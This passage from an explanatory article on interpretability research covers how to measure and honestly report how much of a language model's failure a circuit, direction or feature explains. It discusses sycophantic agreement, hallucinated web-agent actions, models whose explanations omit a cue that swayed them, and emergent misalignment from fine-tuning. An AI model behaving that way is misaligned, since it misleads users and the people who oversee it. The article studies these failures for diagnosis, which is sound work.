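| Gemma-2-27B | 9% | 8 | 1.1 | +1 |
| Phi-4 | 1% | 1 | 41 | +40 |

Two heads in Gemma-2-2B therefore restored more than 100% of the full model's rate. Pandey recommends the absolute change as the headline figure because a low rate in the full model inflates the ratio. The effect in Phi-4 is more than five times the effect in Gemma-2-9B when measured by the ratio, but smaller when measured by the absolute change.

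The absolute change is more stable, but it doesn't measure how much of the failure the heads explain. In Phi-4, the restored head produced sycophantic answers on at least 40 prompts where the full model's answers were not sycophantic. This reveals a tendency that the rest of the model normally suppresses, which could be useful to know, but it doesn't explain the one prompt on which the full model's answer was sycophantic.

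The measured effect of a circuit also depends on whether the metric is a rate or a logit difference. When Pandey restored the shared heads in Mistral-7B, the logit difference between agreeing and disagreeing moved clearly, from −1.43 to −0.87. But the model never agreed with a false answer, however many of the heads Pandey restored, so a user would have seen no effect on sycophancy.

Pandey also set all 13 shared heads in the otherwise intact Gemma-2-2B to zero. Sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging facts hardly changed. (The baseline differs from the 32% above because the tests were separate.) He concludes that the heads carry a signal that the user is wrong, and that the model needs this signal to resist agreeing. A removal effect calculated from these figures would be negative, since removing the heads makes the failure more common. "Two heads restore 100% of the sycophancy"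 is a correct summary of the first experiment, but it would badly mislead an engineer who planned to fix the model by disabling them.

Pandey found that restoring the shared heads' activations in two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama recovered only about 13% of the effect. Ablating the heads did no detectable damage, which he attributes to redundancy in large models. Others' findings about backup heads make this explanation plausible, but most of the mechanism in those models remains unidentified.

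### Steering a behavior and explaining it

Engineers can often change a model's behavior by pushing its activations along a particular direction, which is called *steering*. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) asked whether the directions that work for steering are also the ones the model uses when nobody intervenes. They studied refusal and sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

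Their sycophancy experiment compares the same question under two instructions, one that asks for sycophantic answers and one that asks for the opposite. The failure is a whole response and not a single token, so they prepared a sycophantic answer and a normal answer to each question. They then measured

*M* = average log-probability per token of the sycophantic answer − the same average for the normal answer

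Across 64 questions, *M* was 0.251 under the sycophantic instruction and −0.146 under the other, a natural shift of 0.397. Next, they ran the model with the sycophantic instruction but replaced part of its activations at layer 20 with those from the other run, and calculated how much of the shift disappeared:

| What they replaced at layer 20 | Share of the natural shift removed |
|---|---|
| Only the component along the sycophancy direction | 29.7% |
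| Everything except that component | 48.5% |
| The complete state | 80.8% |

The direction that researchers would use to control sycophancy accounts for less than a third of the change that an ordinary instruction produces. Even replacing the complete state did not remove all of that change, probably because the experiment replaced activations only in the response, so the sycophantic instruction in the prompt could still affect later layers.

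The same direction looks far better explained when the goal is to account for steering. A circuit of 2,998 edges carried 92% of the steering effect to the output. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu also looked for a circuit behind the natural difference between the two instructions. There, 9,776 edges recovered only 16.9% of the difference, although ablating them removed all of it. A circuit of 99,979 edges recovered 76.8%, still below the study's 85% threshold for calling a circuit faithful. If a report gave only the steering circuit, readers could easily mistake a description of how an engineer's intervention travels through the model for an account of the failure.

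The result for refusal was much cleaner. Ablating 3,000 edges that feed the refusal direction changed the model's log-odds of refusing harmful requests from 4.9 to −9.7, and restoring only that direction recovered 94.2% of the loss. However, the test's design favored this outcome, because the researchers had picked the edges for reproducing the direction and took the replacement activations from a run with the direction removed. They did not repeat the test with a natural contrast, such as a harmful request and a harmless one, so it is uncertain how much of the difference between the two behaviors' results comes from the behaviors themselves.

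### Web agents that invent page elements

The least controlled of these failures comes from *agents*, language models that carry out a task in a series of steps. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, November 2026) examines a web agent that tries to use parts of a page that don't exist. At each step, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct received a list of the actions available on a live website and had to choose one. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list. For instance, when asked to find a used Tesla, it tried to type into a nonexistent search box, although it could have clicked "Shop".

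The researchers could predict and control this failure fairly well. A simple classifier that read the model's activations before it generated any output ranked an invented action above a valid one 80% of the time. Steering the model along the classifier's direction corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones.

Aghzal and colleagues had much less success finding the responsible components. They tried many combinations of amplifying attention heads and weakening MLP blocks. The best one corrected 8.9% of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones. Another corrected 5.9% and spoiled 27.6%. They describe their results as only a partial explanation, and several obstacles kept them from explaining more.

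Many components seem to contribute to the agent's invented elements. Multiplying the output of a single MLP block by ten could make the agent invent an element, but the element was a garbled string of characters. The agent's natural errors are sensible phrases for things a website might have, such as "Search make, model, or keyword". A test that counted every invented element as the same failure would have attributed to that block an error it doesn't normally cause.

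The relevant part of the input also varies between steps. Corrupting the list of actions changed the model's choice when the list was its only source for the element. But in half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element before and could recover it from its own history. Even where the list mattered, the experiments did not show which property of the list caused the agent's error.

Another obstacle is the lack of a good counterfactual input. The recovered fraction, the removal effect and interchange interventions all depend on a matched pair of inputs, but two steps from an agent's work usually differ in page, task and history at once. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create matched pairs by deleting the action the agent had correctly chosen, but the agent then invented an element in only 38% of cases. The two runs also stopped being comparable after a single step, because each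 action changes the next page.

The steering direction lost much of its effect after a minor change to how the prompt listed the actions, which suggests it partly reflected the prompt's format rather than a general tendency to invent things. Existing sparse autoencoders yielded no interpretable features that guided the invented actions.

### What each study counted as explained

These studies use such different criteria that their percentages don't belong on one scale:

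| Study | Failure | What counted as explained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Wrong name on the IOI task | The circuit alone gives the same wrong answer | 15% for the published circuit, 75% with 63 additions |
| Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi | Any wrong first word on the IOI task | Removing the feature corrects the answer | None |
| Tan and colleagues | Benchmark failures | Annotators can see a reason in the attribution | Roughly 12% to 18% on three benchmarks |
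| Pandey | Agreeing with a false answer | The restored heads agree as often as the full model | 100% or more in four models, 0% in Mistral-7B |
| Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu | Sycophancy on instruction | Replacing one direction removes the shift | 30% |
| Aghzal and colleagues | Invented page elements | Adjusting chosen components corrects the action | At most 9% |

The highest scores come from matching failure rates, which is a lenient criterion because a circuit can match the model's rate without failing on the same prompts. If a model and a circuit each agree with 32 out of 100 false answers, independently of each other, only about ten of those answers will be the same. The circuit would then restore 100% of the failure rate while reproducing less than a third of the failures.

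## What score would justify calling a mechanism the cause

The suspected heads in the refund assistant recover 80% of the shift toward "60". That falls short of the 85% cutoff for a faithful circuit in two studies from 2026, but just meets the 80% cutoff in another. The researchers who set these cutoffs were not trying to decide when a mechanism causes a failure.

### Where the 85% figure comes from

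The 85% figure goes back to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024), which introduced EAP-IG, a gradient-based method for finding circuits. Earlier work had often judged such methods by how much their circuits overlapped with ones researchers had found by hand. Hanna and colleagues argued that high overlap does not guarantee faithfulness, and compared methods by faithfulness instead. They scored the edges of GPT-2 small in several ways on six simple tasks and built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, or up to 2,000 if none was faithful by then. They aimed for circuits that were small, with 1–2% of the model's 32,491 edges (about 325 to 650), and faithful, with at least 85% of its performance, but they did not derive the 85%.

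A rough number was good enough for comparing methods. Every method was tested on the same model and tasks, with the same ablation, so one that reached 85% with fewer edges had done better.

Later work turned the aim into a definition. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, citing Hanna and colleagues, call a circuit faithful when it recovers at least 85% of the difference between the original and corrupted runs. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, does not count a subgraph below 85% as a circuit. *GKnow* (2026), which studies how gender bias and factual knowledge of gender overlap in language models, uses Hanna and colleagues' method but looks for the smallest circuit that recovers 80%.

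Barez and colleagues concede that such thresholds may lack theoretical grounding and will need empirical calibration. One measure they propose, *debugging utility*, could provide that calibration. It is the increase in the share of errors that people fix when they have an explanation. If engineers given circuits that score 85% fixed no more errors than engineers given circuits that score 60%, the threshold would be in the wrong place.

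### The case for a fixed number and the case against

A fixed threshold makes results easier to compare, and it stops researchers who get 78% from deciding afterward that 75% was enough. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu kept to the threshold and reported that their circuit for natural sycophancy had missed it, at 76.8%.

But whether a circuit passes a threshold can depend on how its score is measured. The refund heads score 80% with the ablated baseline subtracted and 70% without it, so they meet *GKnow*'s standard only when the baseline is subtracted. The IOI circuit's published score of 87% would pass the 85% rule, but Miller and colleagues got scores above and below 87% by changing the ablation.

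The threshold also gives too much weight to small differences in score. In their refusal experiments, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu built two circuits by the same method. The one with 8,699 edges scored 84.87% for faithfulness and the one with 10,699 edges scored 85.61%, so only the larger one counts as faithful. On its own, the larger circuit refused 91% of harmful requests, compared with 98% for the full model. Another circuit, found by a more direct method, scored 86.50% but refused only 75% of requests in a test where the full model refused all of them. The comparison is rough because the first test had 64 prompts and the second had only 16. Still, two circuits with nearly the same faithfulness can differ noticeably in behavior a user would see.

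The choice of threshold can reverse a conclusion. Elimadi fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2 small on the same text, one normally and one with *adversarial training*, which disturbs the model's inputs in the most damaging direction and trains the model to perform well despite this. Both copies solved more than 99% of the IOI prompts. The table gives the number of edges each copy needed to reach a given recovered fraction.

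| Recovered fraction required | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At a 70% threshold, the normally trained model seems to have the simpler mechanism. At 85%, the two models tie, although Elimadi tested only certain circuit sizes and may have missed a difference. At 95%, the adversarially trained model needs an eighth as many edges as the normally trained one. Elimadi therefore rejects a single cutoff and reports several thresholds, but keeps 85% as the minimum.

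*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) avoids cutoffs by averaging performance over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, which gives small circuits more weight than CPR and CMD do. This is a better way to compare discovery methods, but it doesn't help an engineer who has one circuit and wants to know what it explains.

Researchers can also reach a threshold by adding components until the score is high enough. In their study of in-context learning, Gao and Gao kept 79 heads and replaced the output of all the others at the position where the model answers. This circuit kept about 60% of the model's preference for the right label. With 189 heads, the circuit did better than the intact model. Under an 85% threshold, the smaller set would fail and the larger would pass, but researchers would have 110 more heads to explain. Gao and Gao gave up on a minimal set and described populations of heads instead.

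A score of 85% doesn't mean that only 15% remains to be explained. One of Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu's sycophancy circuits recovered 82.0% of the strength of the sycophancy direction. With that circuit ablated, the rest of the model still recovered 40.5%, so the two shares add up to 122.5%. If a model has two redundant routes, each could pass the 85% test separately.

The most basic difficulty is that more than one circuit can meet the same threshold. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines a circuit as faithful within a tolerance ε if running it alone lowers accuracy by no more than ε, and calls circuits *non-unique* if two different ones both qualify. The circuit found for a task may not even be the most faithful one for that task. In *GKnow*, a circuit found for predicting gender from stereotypes was more faithful on a pronoun-based task than the circuit found for the pronoun task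 itself.

A fixed faithfulness threshold is useful as a filter within a study that holds everything else constant. It doesn't justify calling a mechanism the cause, because "the cause" can mean several things and faithfulness is direct evidence for only one of them.

### Four claims about a circuit and a failure

An engineer who writes that a circuit caused a failure could be making any of these claims:

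| Claim | Experiment | Result for the refund heads |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit contributes to the failure | Ablate it and compare with matched random sets | Corrects 90 of 200 errors, against 12 for random sets |
| This failure would not have happened without it | Rerun that prompt with the circuit ablated | True of 90 prompts |
| The circuit is enough to produce the failure | Run that prompt with everything else ablated | True of 150 prompts |
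| The circuit is the whole account | Look for backups, earlier steps and rival circuits | Not established |

The weakest claim is that a circuit contributes to a behavior, and this claim has no natural minimum score. A circuit that changes the outcome slightly but reliably still contributes, as long as its effect exceeds that of a fair control. Many circuits can meet that standard for the same behavior. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, all 75 circuits beat every one of 100 random edge sets of the same size.

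The average removal effect of 40% can't establish whether a particular failure would have happened without the circuit.

Whether a mechanism is sufficient to produce the failure is separate from whether it is necessary, as the AND and OR cases showed, so *Slaying the Hydra* scores the two separately.

No percentage justifies calling a circuit "the cause" of a failure. Even if the circuit reproduces all 200 errors and removing it corrects all 200, the account may still omit the earlier steps that direct the heads to the archived policy. A circuit can be called "a cause" of an error if removing it would have prevented that error, but "the cause" suggests that nothing else deserves mention.

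### Necessity and sufficiency as probabilities

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the two claims about individual failures exact definitions. The *probability of necessity* applies to cases where both the suspected cause and the effect occurred. It is the probability that the effect would have been absent if the cause had been absent:

PN = P(no failure if the circuit were removed | circuit active, failure occurred)

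The *probability of sufficiency* applies to cases where neither occurred. It is the probability that introducing the cause would have produced the effect:

PS = P(failure if the circuit were active | circuit inactive, no failure)

The probability of necessity applies to cases where the heads were active and the assistant gave the wrong answer, which is true of every prompt in the refund log. Ablating the heads corrects 90 of the 200 errors and leaves the other 110, so the probability of necessity is 45% for this log and this ablation.

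Ablating everything except the heads leaves 150 of the 200 errors, or 75%. This figure only approximates the probability of sufficiency, because Pearl defines that probability for cases where no failure occurred, and the log contains only failures. Prompts that have already produced the error may be unusually prone to it, so 75% may overstate how often the heads would cause the error on other prompts.

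The experiment also changes more than Pearl's definition allows. Under that definition, we introduce the cause and let everything else respond normally. Running the heads alone disables every other component, including some that might push the answer back toward "30" and others that might help produce "60".

A closer experiment would start from prompts that the assistant answers correctly, such as the counterfactual versions in which the archived figure is 30. The engineer would insert the heads' activations from the matching failed runs, let the rest of the model respond, and count how often the answer became "60". Because other components may help the heads, this is a weaker test of whether they can work unaided but a better estimate of Pearl's probability. The result would still depend on which correctly answered prompts the engineer chose.

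The two counts also leave out how often necessity and sufficiency occur on the same prompt. The totals of 90 and 150 allow anywhere from 40 to 90 prompts where the heads are both. Since the engineer can run each prompt under both conditions, there is no need to guess. Suppose the results are:

| | Removing the heads corrects the error | Removing them does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heads alone produce "60" | 70 | 80 | 150 |
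| The heads alone do not | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

The case for calling the heads the cause is strongest on the 70 prompts where the error depends on them and needs nothing else beyond what the ablation leaves in place. On 80 prompts, the heads could have produced the error, but something else would have produced it without them. On 20, the heads were necessary but not sufficient. The errors on the remaining 30 need a different or larger explanation, although the heads may still have contributed.

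An engineer can fill in such a table for a language model with fixed weights by running exactly the same prompt with and without the circuit and observing both outcomes. Accident investigators can't, because after a car with worn brakes crashes, nobody can send the same driver down the same road at the same moment with new brakes. Medical researchers have the same problem, since a patient at a given time either takes a drug or doesn't. They compare groups of similar people instead, which gives them the table's totals but only a range for each cell inside.

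This advantage depends on good records, because the engineer needs the same version of the model, the complete prompt and the same settings. If the assistant picks its words at random according to their probabilities, the rerun must also reproduce the random draw, or the engineer should report how much the probability of "60" changed. The circumstances of an agent on a live website may be impossible to reproduce.

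### Matching claims to levels of evidence

Pearl also divided causal questions into three levels, and Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply them to interpretability in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Evidence at one level does not support a claim at a higher one:

- *Association* concerns what goes together. If the refund heads are more active when the assistant makes the error, their activity may predict it, but that doesn't show that they produce it.
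- *Intervention* concerns what a change does on average. Ablating the heads lowers the average logit difference from 2.0 to 0.8, which shows that they influence the answer on prompts like these.
- *Counterfactuals* concern what would have happened in a particular case. The claim that one customer would have received the right answer without the heads belongs here.

Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 papers, comparing the level of each paper's evidence with the level its wording suggested. Roughly half the claims could be read as saying more than the evidence supported. For instance, researchers may ablate a circuit, observe an average effect, then write about "the" circuit for a behavior, which implies there is only one.

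This was a pilot study, and the result depends on how the annotators assigned verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to levels. A reader who interprets "encodes" loosely would find fewer mismatches. Joshi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

They are also cautious about counterfactual claims, which they consider largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for a single forward pass that an engineer can repeat, and their own worked example allows such a claim. If changing an activation makes a jailbroken model refuse a particular prompt, the researcher may say that the change would have caused refusal on that pass, but not that it would do so on other prompts.

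Their caution does expose an ambiguity in "without", because a counterfactual claim has to specify what stays fixed. If backup components can respond during the rerun, it tests whether disabling the heads would have prevented the error. Holding the backups at their original outputs instead tests whether the error depended on the heads given what the rest of the model was doing at the time, and this might correct more than 90 errors.

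### Validation is not identification

Even a well-chosen experiment supports a causal conclusion only under certain assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026) make this point in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. They distinguish *validation*, which measures what changed when researchers intervened, from *identification*, the argument that the change singles out one mechanism. They take the idea from econometrics, where researchers who claim a policy had an effect are expected to state the assumptions under which their data could reveal it.

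For experiments that replace activations, Lin and Liu list three assumptions, which are easy to apply to the refund heads:

- The circuit includes every causal route to the behavior. The refund heads clearly don't, since 110 errors survive their removal.
- The intervention does not activate a dormant route. The test for dormant backups checks this.
- The metric captures the behavior of interest. The logit difference between "60" and "30" does so only if those are the answers that matter. It would miss a change from "60" to "90".

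A high score does not show that these assumptions hold. The three-neuron network described earlier had perfect IIA even though the swap worked through a neuron that is normally inactive.

Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers, including the IOI study, to see how often they state their identification assumptions. None had a section devoted to these assumptions, six discussed them in part, and four did not state them. Two coders then assessed 30 papers and again found none with a dedicated section. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 used a validation score as causal support without stating the assumptions separately, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders.

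The zero out of 30 is weaker evidence than it sounds. The coders worked from titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, and it's rarely possible to tell from an abstract whether the main text has a section on assumptions. Lin and Liu also chose the papers deliberately instead of at random, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. The coders' agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26. The smaller audit did include a search of the main texts, but by only one coder.

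Researchers can also test an assumption without giving it a section. In the IOI study, Wang and colleagues searched for backup heads and for knockouts that would reveal the circuit as incomplete. These were serious tests for parallel routes, although the study didn't describe them that way. Lin and Liu nevertheless write that the study never engaged with the possibility of parallel routes, and they record it as having no test that could have falsified its claim.

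These flaws affect the audit more than the argument, which doesn't depend on how many papers are at fault. Lin and Liu propose that papers disclose their assumptions in five standard items, and they answer several objections. Researchers who regard interpretability as engineering can avoid the requirement by describing their results without causal language. Someone investigating an incident can't do this, because "why did this happen?" is a causal question. Disclosure could also become boilerplate. Lin and Liu share this more practical worry and suggest that reviewers check whether a paper says what evidence would count against each assumption.

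### Deciding in advance what would count against the claim

The best argument for a fixed threshold is that it prevents researchers from adjusting their standards to fit their results. *What Would Falsify It?* also prevents this by fixing the whole procedure in advance, including the controls.

The study pairs multiple-choice questions with a sentence claiming that an expert chose a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models almost never mentioned the cue when asked to explain their answers. The study examines whether the computation behind the explanation still uses the cue.

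Before looking at the final results, the researcher fixed the interventions, the controls and the rules for interpretation. They used one set of questions to develop each method, another to settle remaining choices such as which layer to use, and a third for a single final test. They could not choose the layer based on where the intervention worked best, because that would favor a positive result.

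The strict standard mattered in the most promising case, where most of the intervention's effect did not depend on which option the cue had named. A direction in one model's activations predicted the cue with an R² of 0.95, and intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction in all three repetitions. Many studies would have stopped at that comparison. But a direction fitted to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect.

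Under the study's rules, a failed control means only that the causal claim is "not established". The cue might still influence the explanation through a route that the experiment didn't test. A fourth model met the criterion on one measure, but the real and control interventions had changed its activations by different amounts. The study reports both the pass and this weakness, and does not change the criterion.

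The refund engineer could write similar rules before testing new prompts. One rule could be to drop the claim that these heads matter in particular if ablating them corrects no more errors than ablating the best 5% of matched random sets does. Another could be that an answer of "14" in the planned swap counts against the revised algorithm, in which the heads carry the larger of the two deadlines. A threshold such as 5% is still a convention, but here it is part of a test of a specific claim, and the engineer can't change it after seeing the results.

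### How complete an explanation has to be

Philosophers of science also debate when an account of a mechanism is complete. In 2007, Carl Craver proposed that a good mechanistic explanation describes "all and only" the relevant parts, activities and features of organization, as Baumgartner and Casini (2025) recount in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*. "All" corresponds roughly to completeness in circuit research, and "only" to minimality.

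"Relevant" is the difficult word. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, call a part relevant if it belongs to the mechanism responsible for the phenomenon. Under Craver's test, changing the part should change the phenomenon, and changing the phenomenon should change the part. The refund heads plausibly pass, because ablating them often changes the answer, and replacing the archived 60 with 30 changes the answer and, presumably, what the heads carry. Some philosophers reject the test as incoherent, according to the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*, so it can't settle every dispute about what belongs in a circuit.

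Critics object that if the ideal explanation describes everything relevant, adding detail always improves an explanation, yet scientists deliberately leave details out. Craver denies holding that more detail is always better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he acknowledges that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy and that there are legitimate practical reasons for omitting details.

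Defenders of the mechanistic view add that a detail improves an explanation only if it is relevant to the exact contrast being explained. In circuit research, the counterfactual input already defines such a contrast. The components that make the assistant answer with a number at all don't help explain why it chose "60" over "30", but they are essential to explaining why it gave a number instead of asking which policy applied. The same circuit could therefore fully explain one of these choices and only partly explain the other.

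The contrast also helps determine how much internal detail to include. If all the neurons in an MLP block matter only through the block's total output, listing them individually adds little to an explanation of why the answer was "60". But if one group responds to archived documents and another to current ones, the explanation may need to distinguish between them.

The *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* also distinguishes explaining how something works from explaining how it came about. Circuit scores concern how the trained model works. A customer, a regulator or the company itself may also want to know why the model acquired heads that favor the archived figure. That is a question about its training, which even perfect scores on every test would not answer.

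## Reporting a partial account in an incident analysis

The refund engineer has to write up the failure for people who did not see the experiments. The finding that a circuit accounts for 45% of failures comes from one kind of ablation on 200 prompts, and it leaves out what the ablation does to the assistant's correct answers. If the write-up gives only the percentage, readers may draw unsupported conclusions from it. A product manager may think that disabling the circuit would nearly halve the complaints, and a lawyer may think that the company has no idea what caused the other 55% of failures.

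### What to report beside the percentage

To use the number, a reader needs the following:

1. The failure and the source of the cases. The 45% is a share of 200 logged prompts where the assistant preferred "60" to "30". If the engineer had first discarded every failure without a clean pair of rival tokens, as Tan and colleagues had to do with about four fifths of theirs, the 200 might be all that was left of 1,000. The 90 corrected prompts would then be 9% of the failures.
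2. The metric and the contrast. "Corrected" means that the logit of "30" overtook the logit of "60". The assistant might still have written something else, so a reader who cares about customers also needs to know how many written answers were right.
3. The ablation and the counterfactual inputs. The engineer replaced the heads' activations with those from the same prompt with an archived figure of 30. Average activations might have given a different percentage.
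4. The scores for the circuit alone and for the model without it. The heads recover 80% of the shift toward "60" alone, and removing them undoes 40% of it. The first figure by itself makes the heads look like nearly the whole story, while the second makes them look like a minor part of it.
5. The number of individual failures that the circuit reproduces and that its removal corrects, with an interval. An average can't tell a reader how many customers the explanation covers. Miller and colleagues also recommend evaluating the worst case, which here would mean listing the prompts that the heads explain least well.
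6. A matched control. Random sets of heads correct 12 failures on average. The sets should match the circuit in size and layer, and Pandey also matches the size of the heads' output weights, since removing a head that writes large values may do more damage whatever the head computes.
7. Results on new cases. If the engineer chose the heads by testing them on these 200 prompts, they will probably do better there than elsewhere.
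8. The unexplained remainder and its likely causes. Without this, readers tend to assume that the rest is noise.

If anyone might act on the finding by disabling the heads, the report also needs the number of correct answers that the ablation spoils.

### What the interval covers

The engineer tested all 200 logged prompts, so the count of 90 has no sampling uncertainty, and an account of what happened to past customers can give it alone. A prediction about similar future failures also needs the 95% interval, which is about 38% to 52%.

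The interval is also valid only if the prompts are independent. If the log contains only 40 different wordings, each repeated five times, and the assistant responds the same way to every repetition, the engineer has only 40 independent results. The interval then widens to between 31% and 60%.

A confidence interval computed across prompts leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of ablation, which could easily be larger than the sampling uncertainty. An engineer could test 10,000 prompts and get a very narrow interval around a number that changes with the replacement value. Repeating the test with a second ablation method would be more informative than adding prompts.

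The number of unexplained failures also depends on the test. The engineer could truthfully report 50 (those the heads alone don't reproduce), 110 (those that still occur when the heads are removed) or 30 (those in both groups), so the report has to state which test the number comes from.

### Five disclosures about a causal claim

These items describe the measurement, but a reader also has to judge whether it supports a causal claim. Lin and Liu, who argue that a high score does not by itself identify a mechanism, propose five disclosures for research papers. They suit an incident report equally well:

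| What to disclose | Entry for the refund heads |
|---|---|
| Whether the claim is causal | Yes. With the heads ablated, the assistant would have preferred "30" on 90 of the 200 prompts. |
| The identification strategy | Run each logged prompt with and without the ablation, keeping everything else the same. |
| The assumptions | The replacement activations differ only in what they carry about the archived figure. The rest of the model does not compensate for the ablation. Comparing "60" with "30" captures the error. |
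| A stress test | Repeat the ablation while holding the other components at their normal outputs. |
| What changes if an assumption fails | If the stress test corrects more than 90 errors, more failures depended on the heads than the report states. Disabling the heads would still correct only 90. |

The first disclosure rules out ambiguous wording, which is common in incident reports, such as saying that an error was "linked to" or "associated with" a component. Lin and Liu want the claim's status stated in the abstract, so in an incident report it belongs in the executive summary.

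For each assumption, they ask what it asserts, why it is plausible and what evidence supports it. This gives the engineer a reason to keep the claim narrow. A claim that the heads are the whole cause requires the assumption that no other route produces the error, which the claim about 90 prompts doesn't need.

A company could make the fourth disclosure, the "stress test", without running another experiment. Lin and Liu's summary calls for stressing at least one assumption, but their detailed protocol also accepts a statement of what finding would count against that assumption. This may be reasonable for a research paper, which other groups can test later. Outsiders usually can't rerun a company's incident, so the company's report should include at least one completed test.

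Nor do the five disclosures replace the list above. An author could make all of them without giving a sample size or a control.

### A finding and a misleading version of it

The engineer could write the finding as follows. The results for new failures and for the best random set are invented, like the rest of the example.

> The support assistant gave a refund deadline of 60 days on 200 logged prompts. The current policy allows 30 days, but each prompt also contained an archived policy that allowed 60. Changing the archived figure to 30 corrected all 200 answers. A group of attention heads contributed to the error. When engineers reran each prompt with these heads' activations taken from the version with the changed figure, the model ranked "30" above "60" on 90 of the 200 prompts (45%; 95% interval for similar failures, 38–52%). The same test on 100 random sets of heads, matched for size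 and layer, corrected 12 prompts on average and 31 at most. On 50 failures logged after the engineers had chosen the heads, it corrected 19 (38%; interval 26–52%). Ablating the heads removed 40% of the average shift in logit difference toward "60". With everything else ablated, the heads alone reproduced 80% of that shift and ranked "60" above "30" on 150 prompts. The heads do not account for the whole failure, because ablating them left 110 errors, and on 30 of those the heads alone did not produce the error either. Backup heads may be responsible for some of the 110. The engineers have not found what directs the heads to the archived policy. They have also not checked whether ablating the heads breaks correct answers, so they do not recommend it as a fix.

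A misleading version can use the same measurements:

> The root cause was an internal circuit that copied the refund deadline from an outdated policy. The circuit explains 80% of the error and reproduces it in three out of four cases. Disabling it is 7.5 times as effective as chance. Minor factors account for the remaining 20%.

Every percentage and ratio in this version comes from the real results, and the wording does the damage:

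| Misleading wording | Careful wording | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| "Root cause" | "Contributed to the error" | Most of the errors survive the ablation, and something else directs the heads to the wrong policy. |
| "Copied the refund deadline" | No claim about what the heads compute | The archived figure was always 60, so heads that select the larger figure would give the same results. |
| "Explains 80% of the error" | "Reproduced 80% of that shift" | The 80% is a share of an average logit difference. It is not a share of the failures. |
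| "In three out of four cases" | "On 150 prompts", given together with the 90 | The heads can produce the error on 150 prompts, but removing them would have prevented only 90. |
| "7.5 times as effective as chance" | 90 corrected, against 12 for random sets | The ratio hides the 110 errors that remain. It would be 90 if random sets had corrected one prompt. |
| "Minor factors" | "Ablating them left 110 errors" | Nobody has identified these factors or shown that they are minor. |

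The misleading version also omits the careful version's most useful finding, that changing the archived figure corrected every answer. That experiment required no access to the model's internals. The company should probably first stop putting old policies in the prompt, whatever the engineer learns about the heads.

### How OpenAI reported its analyses of misaligned models

OpenAI has published failure analyses that use model internals. The most relevant is *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), which studies two misbehaving models. One was fine-tuned on inaccurate health information and became misaligned far more broadly, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. The other sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

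For each model, they collected prompts that led sometimes to good completions and sometimes to bad ones. This gave them 35 matched pairs for the first model and 148 for the second. They then looked for sparse-autoencoder features, which they call latents, that favored the bad completion over the good one. Ablating each latent separately would have cost too much, since their autoencoders typically have two million, so they estimated the effect of mean ablation from the gradient:

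δ = −(*g* · *d*)((*a* − *ā*) · *d*)

Here *d* is the latent's direction, *a* is the model's activation at one token of the prompt, *ā* is the average activation over many prompts, and *g* is the gradient of the loss on the completion. The estimate δ is large and positive when the latent is more active than usual and its activity makes that completion more likely. Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged δ over the prompt's tokens, subtracted the good completion's average from the bad one's, and kept the 100 latents with the largest differences.

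They tested these latents by steering, either suppressing a latent in the misbehaving model or amplifying it in a well-behaved one. GPT-5 graded the new completions. The same latent ranked first in both studies. It responds to emotionally charged political writing, and they named it the "provocative" feature. Amplifying it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, the largest increases of any latent tested. These are presumably percentage points, since a relative increase would mean little in a model that had not been misbehaving.

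Judged by the list above, the report is strong on method and controls. It gives the number of pairs, the exact formula and the formula's weaknesses. It also compares the latents chosen by attribution with the typical effect of steering with a random latent, and with the 100 latents whose activity differed most between the misbehaving and well-behaved models. The latents chosen by attribution had larger effects on average.

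Dupre la Tour and Mossing do not state what share of the original bad completions depended on the provocative feature, or on all 100 latents together, so they can't report what share remains unexplained. The 53% figure measures how a different model behaves when researchers force the latent on. This is evidence that the latent can produce misalignment, but it doesn't show how much of the first model's misalignment the latent produced.

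The account may also miss the most persistent failures, because a prompt that always produced a bad completion could not supply a matched pair. Dupre la Tour and Mossing set out to find a better way to select latents, and their evidence suggests they found one. They also argue that attribution is the better method for estimating which latents "actually caused" a given completion. To confirm this for the logged completions, they would have to ablate the latents and measure how much less probable those completions became.

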